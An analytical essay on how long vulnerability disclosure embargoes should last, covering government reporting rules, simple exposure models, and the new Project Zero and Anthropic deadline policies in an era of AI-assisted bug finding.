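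Trust also helped after the Dirty Frag embargo failed. Kim and the distributions agreed within hours to publish everything, so administrators learned how to protect themselves before the packages were ready. But this trust covers only people who have accepted the embargo's terms. SiCk had not accepted them and so broke no promise, and the same will be true of the next person who recognises a public fix. Red Hat also has a commercial interest in a system that gives it early access to flaws, although its customers benefit too.

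### Governments that must be told

Some laws add governments to the parties that share an embargo. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, imposes reporting duties from 11 September 2026 on manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU. Most of the Act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

Once a manufacturer has reliable evidence that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go through a shared platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale.

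The Act requires a manufacturer to report a flaw once attackers are using it, not when a researcher finds it, so most embargoes continue as before. If the maker of the hospital's scanner had discovered on 12 April that attackers were using the image-library flaw, it would have had to send a warning by 13 April, 11 days before the fix came out.

In October 2023, while the Act was still a draft, dozens of security experts objected in an open letter that it would give many government agencies a running list of unfixed flaws. An intelligence service could use the list for its own attacks, and criminals could try to steal it. The final text reduces this danger by letting the national team delay sharing a report for security reasons, including while coordinated disclosure is under way. At least one attacker already knows each flaw on the list, so the remaining danger is that others learn of it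 before users can install a fix.

China's rule affects ordinary embargoes much more, because it applies whether or not anyone is exploiting the flaw. Since September 2021, companies that provide network products in China have had to report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. The rules also restrict sending details of unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's provider.

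The ministry has shown that it expects early reports. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library, to the library's maintainer, the Apache Software Foundation. The following month, the ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

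The main objection is that the ministry may use the reports for more than defence. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traces how reports can reach organisations connected with China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service whose hackers could use the reports in attacks. The study doesn't show how often they do so.

A finder who shares an embargoed flaw with a company covered by the Chinese rule should assume that the government will know about it two days later. The government could then have the details for 88 days before publication under a 90-day embargo, or for 12 days under a 14-day embargo.

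## What an embargo length should depend on

Setting the deadline too late gives an attacker months to use a flaw that nobody else knows about, but setting it too early tells every attacker about the flaw before anyone can fix it. Economists studied this tradeoff in the 2000s, when CERT/CC's 45-day limit was still new.

### What economists found

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body, such as CERT/CC, that chooses how long to wait before publishing a flaw, and a vendor that then chooses when to release a patch. The public body wants to minimise the total cost to society. The vendor bears only part of its customers' losses from attacks, and a quicker patch costs it more. Attackers may find the flaw on their own during the wait, and all of them know about it after publication.

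In this model the vendor usually patches later than would be best for society, because its customers suffer much of the harm from delay. The public body can correct this by setting an earlier deadline, and sometimes the vendor then releases its patch on the day of the deadline. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which adapts the model to decisions about releasing AI systems, describes the best deadline as long enough for the vendor to patch but short enough to make it act.

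Arora and colleagues also found that giving a vendor more time doesn't always lead to a better patch, and that the best deadline is shorter when some users can protect themselves with a workaround. However, those users can make things worse for the ones who can't.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to test whether publishing a flaw makes vendors patch it faster. At any given moment, a vendor was about two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was already public. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws. The study is good evidence that publication puts pressure on vendors, but a deadline is supposed to work mainly through the threat of publication, which the study did not measure directly.

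More recent figures suggest that vendors do work to the deadline. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which allows 120 days. For flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Chrome's developers fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026. Differences between the products explain part of this gap, but the ZDI median is unlikely to have stayed just under the limit for eleven years by coincidence.

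### A small model

A simplified model shows how much faster vendors would have to be for a shorter deadline to be worthwhile. It uses the deadline D, the mean fix time m, and the daily rate r at which attackers find the flaw independently. It assumes that an unfinished fix has the same chance of being finished each day, so the chance that a flaw is still unfixed after t days is exp(−t/m).

Users face two kinds of exposure. If the vendor misses the deadline, everyone knows about a flaw that has no fix. The average number of such days is

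Public days = m × exp(−D/m)

With a 90-day deadline and a mean fix time of 45 days, 13.5% of flaws are still unfixed at the deadline, and those take another 45 days on average to fix. Averaged across all flaws, the time spent public but unfixed is therefore 6.1 days. A mean of 45 days is realistic for Project Zero's past reports, since vendors had not fixed about 15% of those flaws by day 90.

Before the deadline, users are exposed if an attacker has found the flaw and the vendor hasn't fixed it. Adding up the chance of this for each day of the embargo gives

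Secret days = ∫ from 0 to D of exp(−t/m) × (1 − exp(−rt)) dt

The table uses an r of ln 2 / 90, or about 0.0077 a day, at which attackers would find half of all flaws within 90 days. This rate is illustrative and probably high.

| Deadline | Mean fix time | Public days | Secret days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 6.1 | 7.8 | 13.8 |
| 30 days | 45 days | 23.1 | 2.1 | 25.2 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
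| 90 days | 15 days | 0.04 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

(The totals are rounded after adding.)

If vendors keep working at the same speed, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 nearly doubles the exposure. Attackers may already know about a flaw while it is secret, but they certainly know once it is public. If a day when attackers know about the flaw counts equally before and after publication, publishing before a fix is ready can't reduce total exposure, so a shorter deadline helps only by making vendors fix flaws faster.

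Under a 30-day deadline, the mean fix time has to fall from 45 days to about 31 just to match the original total of 13.8, which is a large but not unrealistic improvement. If it falls to 15 days, exposure drops by more than three quarters. A vendor that fixed flaws in 15 days without any pressure would protect users even better under a 90-day deadline, but few vendors are likely to be that quick if delay has no consequences.

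The same reasoning favours having no deadline only if vendors would still fix vulnerabilities about as quickly without one. With a mean fix time of 45 days, unlimited secrecy would give a total of 11.6 days, slightly better than the 90-day deadline, but users would be worse off if the mean rose above 50 days. Fixes were taking over six months before deadlines were introduced, which suggests that the mean would rise well above 50 days.

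The model ends when the vendor releases a fix, so it omits the patch gap. If a user takes 55 days to install the update, as the hospital did, the exposure in every row may be up to 55 days longer. Fifty-five days is more than twice the difference between the best and worst rows.

### When a public day is better or worse than a secret one

The conclusion changes if public and secret days are not equally dangerous. Publication lets users switch off a vulnerable feature or block certain traffic, which they can't do while the flaw is secret. It also reveals the flaw to attackers who would never have found it themselves. The table below repeats the calculation, counting each public day as one-fifth as dangerous as a secret day, equally dangerous, or five times as dangerous.

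| Deadline | Mean fix time | One fifth | The same | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 9.0 | 13.8 | 38.2 |
| 30 days | 45 days | 6.7 | 25.2 | 117.6 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 1.4 | 3.0 | 11.1 |
| 90 days | 15 days | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

If users can avoid most of the danger once they know about a flaw, a 30-day deadline is better than a 90-day one even when vendors don't speed up. With a mean fix time of 45 days, this is true whenever a day on which an unfixed flaw is public does less than about a third as much harm as a day on which it is secret. If publication attracts many more attackers, a deadline that expires before the fix is ready does a lot of harm. If a public day is five times as harmful as a secret one, the mean fix time would have to fall to about 25 days for a 30-day deadline to match a 90-day one.

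For a fixed fix time, the best moment to publish is when the chance that an attacker already knows about the flaw equals w, the harm of a public day relative to a secret one. The best deadline is then

D = −ln(1 − w) / r

At the assumed rate, this gives 29 days if w is 0.2 and 90 days if w is 0.5. If w is 1 or more, there is no best deadline, because waiting longer always reduces the total. At the old rediscovery estimate of 5.7% a year, the best deadline would be nearly four years even if w were 0.2. When rediscovery was that rare, the only good reason for a 90-day deadline was its effect on vendors.

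The difference between deadlines shrinks if publication makes vendors two and a half times as fast, as in the 2010 study by Arora and colleagues. The average wait after a missed deadline then falls from 45 days to 18. Counting both kinds of day equally, the total is 10.2 days under a 90-day deadline and 11.3 under a 30-day one. The lowest possible total is 10.0 days, with a deadline of about 66 days. On these assumptions, the exact deadline matters much less than the intensity of the debate suggests.

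Nobody has measured w for current attacks, and it surely differs between flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites research from 2012 in which attacks on a flaw could increase by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI makes this worse for organisations that patch slowly, because attackers can turn a disclosure into an exploit faster and look for similar flaws nearby. But attackers never use most published flaws. Publication also helped administrators who could disable the kernel modules affected by Dirty Frag, though a hospital with a scanner it cannot modify would not get that benefit.

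### Is the 90-day norm dead?

Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* summarises the case made by Himanshu Anand, who built the React test described earlier. He argues from how quickly others can rediscover and exploit a flaw. In late April 2026, Anand reported a flaw that let customers of a website buy goods without paying. The company replied that he was the eleventh person to report it since March. He reasoned that other people had probably found it too and kept quiet.

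Attackers also seem to be rediscovering flaws that are still under embargo. In October 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the embargo ended.

Suppose attackers find half of all flaws within ten days instead of 90. With a mean fix time of 45 days and both kinds of day counting equally, the total is 34.1 days under a 90-day deadline and 34.8 under a 30-day one. The embargo is almost useless in this case because an attacker usually knows about the flaw before the vendor fixes it. The shorter deadline adds only 0.7 days to the total, so it would reduce the total overall if it sped up the average fix by a single day.

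This is the best version of Anand's argument, and it is strong. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a compatible result with a different model, in which a vendor discloses a flaw by releasing an update and users decide whether to install it. In that model, disclosure can be the best policy only if attackers can search for zero-days with little effort, and AI reduces that effort.

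But the argument depends on attackers rediscovering flaws at a rate that nobody has observed across many flaws, and Mosk's study is evidence against it. The study compares large US technology firms that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview with Chinese firms that had none. The US firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, yet the share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. Most of the fall came from flaws that attackers were already exploiting on the day of disclosure. Attackers apparently hadn't yet found most of the extra flaws. The size of the effect is uncertain because the two groups follow different disclosure rules, and the result may not hold once such models are widely available.

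Anand's own conduct also shows that secrecy still has some value. He kept the details of the payment flaw vague because the company had not fixed it. He mainly demands that vendors fix critical flaws immediately, and the model supports this for any deadline.

*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026), by a maintainer of the OCaml web library cohttp, argues that embargoes no longer provide extra time because an AI agent needs only a rough idea of where to look. Given the general type of flaw and the affected code, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related problems, and it built an exploit against a local server in under a minute.

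That is a good reason to be careful about hints, but not to abandon secrecy. Madhavapeddy cites a 2024 experiment in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of 15 flaws when given their descriptions and 7% without them. Current models need much less help, but if a rumour makes such a difference, preventing one has some value.

### The case for more time

Defenders of longer embargoes point out that AI has sped up discovery more than the work that follows it. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) argues, much as Red Hat does, that specialists still have to turn findings into reliable fixes and advice. The ZDI figures give this some support. The median fix in the most recent quarter took 148 days, the longest in the series and well beyond the 120-day limit, although the quarter included only 28 fixed cases.

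Rushed fixes may also fail. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% did not fully remove the flaw. If hurrying doubled this share and each failure exposed users for another 15 days, the extra failures would add about one day of exposure per flaw. In the first table, reducing both the deadline and the mean fix time by two thirds saves almost 11 days, so a moderate loss of quality would be acceptable. This conclusion doesn't extend to fixes that cause other damage, such as disabling medical equipment, because the model doesn't include it.

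Other defenders use the embargo to prepare. *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (Space Rogue, 2026) describes how the security company Semgrep received notice of a serious flaw less than a day before the planned announcement. Semgrep added detection to its product and wrote to customers. Then other companies published about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. This case is a convincing argument for keeping to an agreed date, but it does little to justify a three-month embargo, because Semgrep's preparation took only hours.

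### Shrinking deadlines in steps

If vendors need time to become faster, a finder can shorten the deadline gradually, as Project Zero is doing. Silvanovich reports that vendors raised three objections to an immediate cut: flaws would become public while vendors were still improving their procedures, vendors might fix the flaws with the shortest deadlines before more severe ones, and some vendors might decide they couldn't meet the deadline and stop trying.

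The model illustrates the first objection. Counting both kinds of day equally, these are the mean fix times at which each deadline does no worse than the original 90 days:

| Deadline | Total if the mean stays at 45 days | Mean needed to match 13.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 13.8 | 45 days |
| 60 days | 17.1 | about 40 days |
| 30 days | 25.2 | about 31 days |

Cutting the embargo to 60 days is a modest risk. If vendors don't speed up in response, it adds about three days of exposure, while an immediate cut to 30 days adds more than 11. Vendors need to become only about 11% faster for the 60-day embargo to break even.

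The second objection is harder to test with this model because it treats each flaw separately. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models an organisation with a limited repair queue that gets worse at sorting urgent flaws from minor ones when overloaded. If a vendor meets a finder's deadline by postponing other repairs, the finder's statistics improve, but users may be no safer. To tell whether this had happened, the finder would need to know how long the vendor's other flaws had waited for repair.

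Mosk's results are more encouraging. The firms with early access fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, even though they disclosed more than twice as many. But these are some of the richest software companies in the world, and volunteers with a backlog may not be able to do the same.

Critics of a gradual approach can reply that attackers won't follow the timetable. Every month at 90 days leaves users exposed to flaws that vendors could have fixed sooner. Silvanovich accepts that the benefits of delay are declining, but still expects some in the short term. Announcing the later cuts in advance partly answers the criticism, because it gives vendors a reason to fix flaws faster before the deadline changes. But a fixed calendar would shorten the deadline even if vendors hadn't improved. Checking fix times before each cut would be safer, although a vendor could then delay the next cut by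 staying slow.

### Should severity set the deadline?

People who think severity should affect embargoes disagree on how. Anand wants embargoes for critical flaws to be as short as possible, while the curl project now reserves embargoes for serious flaws and handles the rest in public.

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its public issue tracker. High- and critical-severity flaws stay private until a release with a fix is ready. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg writes that over the last few years the team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below high severity. The change therefore removes most of the project's secret work.

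Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, explains why that work is so tiring. Maintainers have to remember who knows what about each flaw. They can't put the fix in the public repository, run their usual public tests on it or ask the wider community to review it. Bressers thinks most leaks happen because somebody forgets one of many steps. Bressers recommends curl's approach to other projects, while admitting that its effects are still speculative.

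Silvanovich rejects severity as a basis for deadlines because it doesn't change how likely attackers are to find a flaw. The model partly supports this view. If a flaw is ten times as harmful, it does ten times the harm each day, whether it is secret or public, so the best deadline stays the same.

The model doesn't include the extra work of keeping a flaw secret. With a mean fix time of 45 days and equal weights, a 90-day embargo reduces exposure by about 31 days, from 45 to 13.8. Maintainers do roughly the same extra work for that reduction whether the flaw is trivial or critical. Severity is therefore a good basis for deciding whether a flaw needs an embargo, even if it is a poor basis for choosing the length. Maintainers may also fix flaws faster when they work in public. If that reduced the mean fix time from 45 days to 14, users would be about as safe as under the embargo.

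Curl's rule could lead people to publish a high-severity flaw because they misjudged it as minor. Gustafsson (2023), a curl developer, raised this risk years earlier in *Proposed SECURITY-PROCESS updates*, after Stenberg suggested fixing low- and medium-severity flaws through ordinary public code changes that didn't mention security. Suppose a project handles 100 supposedly minor flaws in public, and one is 100 times as harmful as each of the others. That mistake would cause about half the harm from the extra exposure. Curl reduces the risk by letting reporters who are unsure start in private, but this doesn't help when a reporter is confident and wrong.

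Shortening deadlines for severe flaws is also difficult because finders and maintainers often disagree about ratings, as the gap between Claude's ratings and maintainers' shows. If a "critical" rating shortened the deadline by 60 days, the vendor would have good reason to dispute it, and both sides would argue when they could be working on the fix. Moving urgent flaws up the repair queue avoids this, because vendors can do it without renegotiating a public date.

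### One deadline for every flaw

A uniform deadline is easier to manage than deadlines set case by case when a finder reports several flaws a week. Silvanovich writes that negotiating with vendors, including over whether a flaw counts as fixed, is becoming unmanageable. Software can apply the same deadline to every report, and vendors know it in advance.

Another, less obvious argument for uniformity is that the formula for the best deadline doesn't include the fix time. If two flaws are equally easy for attackers to find and publication is equally useful to users of the affected software, they should have the same deadline, even if one vendor takes three times as long as the other to produce a fix. Giving the slower vendor more time would also reward it for being slow.

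The other two quantities do vary, though. If attackers find one type of flaw three times as fast as another, its best deadline is a third as long. When w is 0.2, that is about 10 days instead of 29. Differences of this size are plausible, since small models in the AISLE test found flaws in web languages much more reliably than flaws in C. A finder could estimate these differences by repeating its searches, and set shorter deadlines for flaws that turn up in every run.

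For now, these estimates are probably too uncertain to justify a separate date for each flaw. A finder that gets them wrong would lose the simplicity of a common deadline and gain little. Separate dates will be easier to justify if finders publish how often others report the same flaws, sorted by type of software.

### Systems that are hard to fix

Some products can't meet a short deadline. Processor makers can't replace chips they have already sold, and a manufacturer may need months to test new firmware for a medical scanner. Project Zero has occasionally allowed more time, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two design flaws in common processors. Silvanovich says that Project Zero will continue to do so.

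A longer embargo helps these products less than it seems to if attackers find flaws quickly. Suppose the mean fix time is 180 days, and both kinds of day count equally:

| Attackers find | Total with a 90-day deadline | Total with a 180-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Half of flaws in 90 days | 127 | 112 |
| 5.7% of flaws in a year | 110 | 68 |

At the lower rate, doubling the deadline prevents well over a third of the exposure. At the higher rate it prevents only about an eighth, because an attacker is likely to know about the flaw long before the vendor fixes it. An exception therefore makes most sense for a flaw that is hard to find as well as hard to fix. The two don't always go together. Meltdown was hard to fix, but several teams discovered it independently before it became public in January 2018.

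The length of an embargo should also depend on whether users can protect themselves without a fix. A hospital that learned of a flaw in its scanner could disconnect the machine from the network, even if the manufacturer's firmware update were six months away. If a public day is only a fifth as harmful as a secret one, then at the higher rate, extending the deadline from 90 days to 180 increases the weighted total from 40 days to 59, because the extension delays a warning that users could act on.

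## The new deadlines of Project Zero and Anthropic

Project Zero announced its new policy on 13 November 2026, and Anthropic followed three days later. Both think other people are now more likely to find a flaw while it is under embargo. Anthropic also says that models can help write fixes, so repairs are no longer limited by how fast people work. Silvanovich adds that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, and that Project Zero reports too many flaws to negotiate over each one.

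Project Zero's new rules fit into a few lines, while Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows for many circumstances.

| Clause | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others |
| Start date | 13 November 2026 | Reports made from 1 January 2027 |
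| Severity | No effect | Sets the deadline, and Anthropic usually accepts the maintainer's rating |
| Extensions | None | 14 days on request, if the maintainer is making progress |
| Active exploitation | 7 days, under Google's policy | 7 days, plus 7 if the maintainer is working on a fix |
| Unresponsive maintainer | No separate rule | Outside coordinator after 15 days, publication at the deadline |
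| Publication after a fix | On the fixed date, or earlier if the vendor asks | Full technical details about 30 days after the fix |
| Exceptions | Flaws that others have published, and rare cases such as Spectre and Meltdown | Software that is hard to update, changes to standards, flaws shared by many projects, findings that no person has reviewed |

### Fixed dates and judgement calls

Project Zero calls its rule "Full X", where X is the number of days from report to publication. The team will still track whether the vendor has fixed the flaw, but a fix no longer changes the publication date. Silvanovich explains that it often took several messages to agree on whether a flaw counted as fixed. She expects agreement to get harder as vendors try temporary measures, such as switching off the vulnerable code.

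Anthropic has kept rules that take more work to apply than Project Zero's because they rely much more on staff judgement. For a single flaw, staff may have to agree on the severity with the maintainer, decide whether the maintainer has made enough progress for an extension, and find out when a patch became available. Project Zero counted 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline in its first eleven years. Anthropic had sent more than twice that many reports by November 2026, most of them since May.

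Many of Anthropic's reports may get the longer deadline, because maintainers often rate flaws lower than Claude does. If they disagree as often as Garrity found, about two in five reports would move from 30 days to 45.

There may be no clear deadline for findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. The new limits don't cover these findings, and in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, Zorz (2026) points out that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to them. This could affect many reports, since Anthropic had sent well over half of its reports without an outside firm's check, although its own staff may have reviewed some of them.

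Project Zero also dropped a rule it had followed since 2020. When the team found a variant of a flaw it had already reported, it added the details to the existing report, which Willis noted might already be public, and did not start a new deadline. A variant will now presumably get its own full embargo, which gives the vendor more time to repair an incomplete fix.

Anthropic lets reports that are already open keep their old deadlines, but Silvanovich doesn't say whether Project Zero will do the same when its deadline changes on 2 February. If it does, a flaw reported on 1 February will become public on 2 May, and one reported a day later will become public earlier, on 3 April.

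### One flaw reported on 1 March 2027

Suppose each organisation reports the same high-severity flaw on 1 March 2027, when Project Zero's deadline will be 60 days. The table shows when the technical details would become public under each policy and under Project Zero's 2021 rules.

| Vendor releases a fix | "90 + 30" | Project Zero | Anthropic | Anthropic, with an extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
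| Day 20 (21 March) | 20 April | 30 April | 20 April | Not needed |
| Day 40 (10 April) | 10 May | 30 April | 31 March | 10 May |
| Day 50 (20 April) | 20 May | 30 April | 31 March | 14 April |
| Not by day 90 | 30 May | 30 April | 31 March | 14 April |

If the vendor fixes the flaw on day 20, Project Zero publishes ten days later than it would have under its old "90 + 30" rules, which released the details 30 days after the fix. Publication is later than under those rules for any flaw fixed in the first 30 days. Under the current 90-day deadline, it is later for any flaw fixed in the first 60 days. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a flaw fixed on day 47, with details released on day 77. Under the current deadline, Project Zero would release them on day 90.

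The delay could affect most flaws. In the previous section's model, with a mean fix time of 45 days and no grace period, details would have come out on day 65 on average under "90 + 30". Compared with that, the 90-day rule delays publication by about 25 days, and the 60-day rule brings it forward by only five. The 30-day rule will be the first under which no flaw's details can come out later than under "90 + 30". Until then, vendors can avoid the extra wait by requesting early publication, which no longer requires Project Zero's agreement.

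The shorter deadlines matter most for unfixed flaws. The maintainer of the image library took 50 days to fix the flaw, so Anthropic would have published before the fix, even with an extension. Project Zero would have published ten days after the fix, but four days before the distribution shipped its package. If the maintainer had persuaded Anthropic that the flaw was of medium severity, the deadline would have been 15 April, and an extension would have moved it to 29 April, nine days after the fix.

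Anthropic's rules give vendors a strong reason to release a fix just before the deadline. A fix on day 29 keeps the full details private until day 59, but a vendor that finishes on day 31 without an extension is too late. That could lead a vendor to ship a fix it hasn't properly tested. Under Project Zero's rule, a fix on day 59 gives users one day to install it before publication, and each day earlier gives them one more. This incentive is steadier, but Project Zero tried it in 2020 with a fixed 90-day period and saw no significant change in how fast vendors worked.

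### Whether to hold back details after a fix

A finder can reveal that a flaw exists without explaining how it works. In July 2025, Willis announced a trial in which Project Zero publishes the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. For the flaw in the example, this would happen around 8 March. The trial was meant to alert downstream companies that they would soon have a fix to pass on. The November announcement doesn't mention the trial, although Project Zero's website still links to a page for it.

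Willis argued that such a notice doesn't help attackers, since everyone knows that complex software has flaws. His argument is still reasonable for an operating system with millions of lines of code. For a small library, attackers can now use the name alone to decide where to point a model. Madhavapeddy's agent, however, also had the general type of flaw to work from, which Project Zero leaves out. Anthropic is more cautious and doesn't name the project in its public ledger until the disclosure window closes.

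The two organisations disagree more sharply about full technical details. Project Zero no longer waits 30 days after a fix to publish them, because attackers can learn the same things from the patch. Silvanovich adds that the wait, which she calls "soak time", can create "a false sense of secrecy", meaning that users may think they have longer to update than they do. This is plausible, but she cites no measurements.

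Anthropic has cut the time it waits before publishing detailed information about exploitation from 45 days to 30. It still considers the wait useful to give downstream users time to install the fix. Anthropic may publish sooner if the details are already known or would help defenders stop attacks, and later if the patch is unusually hard to install.

Each side is right about a different kind of detail. In Anthropic's tests, the best public model could usually trigger a flaw after studying its fix, but rarely built an exploit. Publishing an explanation and a proof of concept therefore saves an attacker with such a model little work, while a finished exploit would give the attacker what the model usually couldn't produce. Project Zero accepted in its older guidance that attackers may quickly reuse a complete exploit chain.

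Explaining a patch also helps defenders. Project Zero has long argued that an attacker can study one promising patch in depth, while defenders can't study every patch they receive that closely. A hospital can now ask a model to explain a patch, so withholding the explanation harms defenders less than it used to, but it also does less to hinder attackers.

The best compromise is probably to publish an explanation of the vulnerability soon after the fix and hold back any working exploit for longer. Anthropic's policy is close to this, because the company promises to share some details once a patch is out and the full details later. But the policy doesn't define what the first details will include, and defenders will gain little if they get only a short advisory at that stage.

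Thirty days is also a rough compromise on timing. Going by the figures from Qualys and Verizon, organisations can patch most of their affected machines in that time, but the typical organisation needs longer to patch all of them. Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose 30 days over 45.

Project Zero's rule doesn't fully follow from its argument that secrecy after a fix is useless. If the vendor fixes the flaw on day 20, Project Zero still withholds the details for another 40 days, longer than Anthropic does. Publishing on day 20 would fit the argument better, but Project Zero would then again have to decide when a flaw is fixed, which it wants to avoid. The simplicity of a fixed date therefore explains the rule better than the argument against secrecy does.

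Some vendors are starting to publish less detail about the flaws they fix. Cisco, which makes network equipment, will no longer publish separate advisories for some flaws that it finds itself and considers less risky. It will fix them in "hardening releases" that each cover many flaws found with AI. Cisco plans to announce these releases twice a month and to name the affected products a week ahead. Customers will know which version to install, but will find it harder to judge how urgently they need it. Attackers can still compare the old version with the new one to look for the flaws.

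### Vendors' objections

Before settling on its schedule, Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. They worried that Project Zero would publish before they were ready, that minor flaws would displace serious ones, and that vendors would give up on impossible deadlines. Silvanovich answers that the gradual schedule is "challenging but realistic". She hopes it will lead vendors to improve their procedures for every flaw, including those that other people report.

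Project Zero has some evidence that deadlines can make vendors act faster. In its older guidance, it reports that one vendor responded 40% faster over a seven-year period and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. It names neither vendor, and other changes at those companies may have contributed. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline. It argued that more finders should set deadlines, so that vendors would have to rank flaws by importance. Anthropic's policy will help test this argument, because it gives many more reports a short deadline.

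Project Zero will cut its deadline for new reports from 90 to 60 days too soon to learn from the new rules. A flaw reported on the day of the announcement reaches its 90-day deadline on 11 February 2027, nine days after that cut. The cut to 30 days comes eleven months after the first, which leaves Project Zero enough time to see how vendors cope and to postpone it if they can't.

Losing the grace period may hurt vendors as much as the first cut. Project Zero published 3% of the flaws it counted between 2015 and 2025 before they were fixed. Without the grace period, that share would have been 15%, unless vendors had worked faster. The figures support Project Zero's claim that a fix usually arrives soon after a missed deadline, since vendors needed no more than two extra weeks for four fifths of the late fixes. But the wait could be much longer after a 30-day deadline.

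Anthropic's problem is instead that maintainers may not believe it will enforce its deadlines. Project Zero extended its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, including Spectre and Meltdown (216 days). Anthropic acknowledges that it still holds high- and critical-severity reports past its current 90-day limit. It is giving those maintainers another 30 days before it publishes the reports on its dashboard. Zorz points out that these flaws have already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one.

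Anthropic doesn't say how many reports are overdue. Its dashboard totals imply that several hundred reports of all severities had gone more than 90 days without a patch by early November, even allowing for some duplicates and mistakes. If Anthropic publishes the overdue reports as promised, maintainers will have reason to take the 30-day deadline seriously, but attackers may learn of many unfixed flaws at once. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't say what will happen to overdue reports of lower severity.

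### What maintainers think of 30 days

No vendor or maintainer appears to have published a detailed response to either policy. The closest thing is GNOME's argument for shortening its own deadline. In July 2026, GNOME, which develops a desktop for Linux, cut that deadline from 90 days to 30 for reports made from 1 August. GNOME (2026) explained that its maintainers typically fixed a flaw within one to three weeks or not at all. The remaining weeks of secrecy only delayed publication, after which contributors outside the maintainer's team sometimes tried to write the fix.

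The previous section's model leaves out a benefit of publication. If a volunteer is never going to fix a flaw, publishing it lets other people find out about it, and one of them might fix it. GNOME considered immediately publishing flaws found by AI, as the Linux kernel project has chosen to do, but thought this would put unkind pressure on maintainers.

Sebastian Pipping, an open-source developer, hoped that other projects wouldn't copy the change. He didn't want a 30-day deadline applied to his own work, especially as several reports sometimes arrive at nearly the same time. Coopersmith (2026) replied in *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* that GNOME was claiming that maintainers fix very few flaws between day 31 and day 90, not that they fix most within 30 days.

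GNOME's reasoning is sound for GNOME, but Pipping is right that it may not apply elsewhere. Vendors typically take most of the 120 days that the Zero Day Initiative allows, so many evidently use the later weeks. A 30-day deadline would help them only if they could start sooner.

In a later GNOME post, *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*, the same coordinator told volunteers that a due date on a report is "only a disclosure deadline". They are free to decide that a flaw isn't worth their time, particularly when large technology companies use the software without contributing to it. This takes some pressure off volunteers but doesn't protect users when the date arrives.

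By then GNOME's coordinator had also stopped tracking new reports, and nobody had volunteered to take over. From January, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days, instead of 30. Projects like GNOME that have nobody responsible for following up on reports are the most likely to miss that deadline.

### Other finders' limits

Project Zero's decisions have influenced other finders before. The Record's *Google's Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure rules to add patch cushion* reported in 2021 that much of the security community had adopted its rules as an unofficial standard. The most recent published versions of several other policies still have their older limits. These are the dates on which each organisation would normally publish the flaw reported on 1 March 2027 if it remained unfixed:

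| Organisation | Limit | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| GNOME | 30 days | 31 March |
| Anthropic | 30 or 45 days | 31 March or 15 April |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | 15 April |
| Project Zero | 60 days | 30 April |
| Google, company-wide | 90 days | 1 June |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | 29 June |

If a deadline falls on a weekend or a US public holiday, Google moves it to the next working day, so its date is 1 June instead of 30 May. In August 2026, Google's company-wide policy still included the 14-day extension that Project Zero has abolished.

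The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) has the longest limit but is the strictest with vendors that don't reply. It may publish 15 business days after first contacting them (22 March in this example). If a vendor's earlier patch was faulty, ZDI shortens the deadline to 30 days for a critical flaw that attackers are using or are about to use, 60 days for other serious flaws if the patch gave some protection, and 90 days for the rest.

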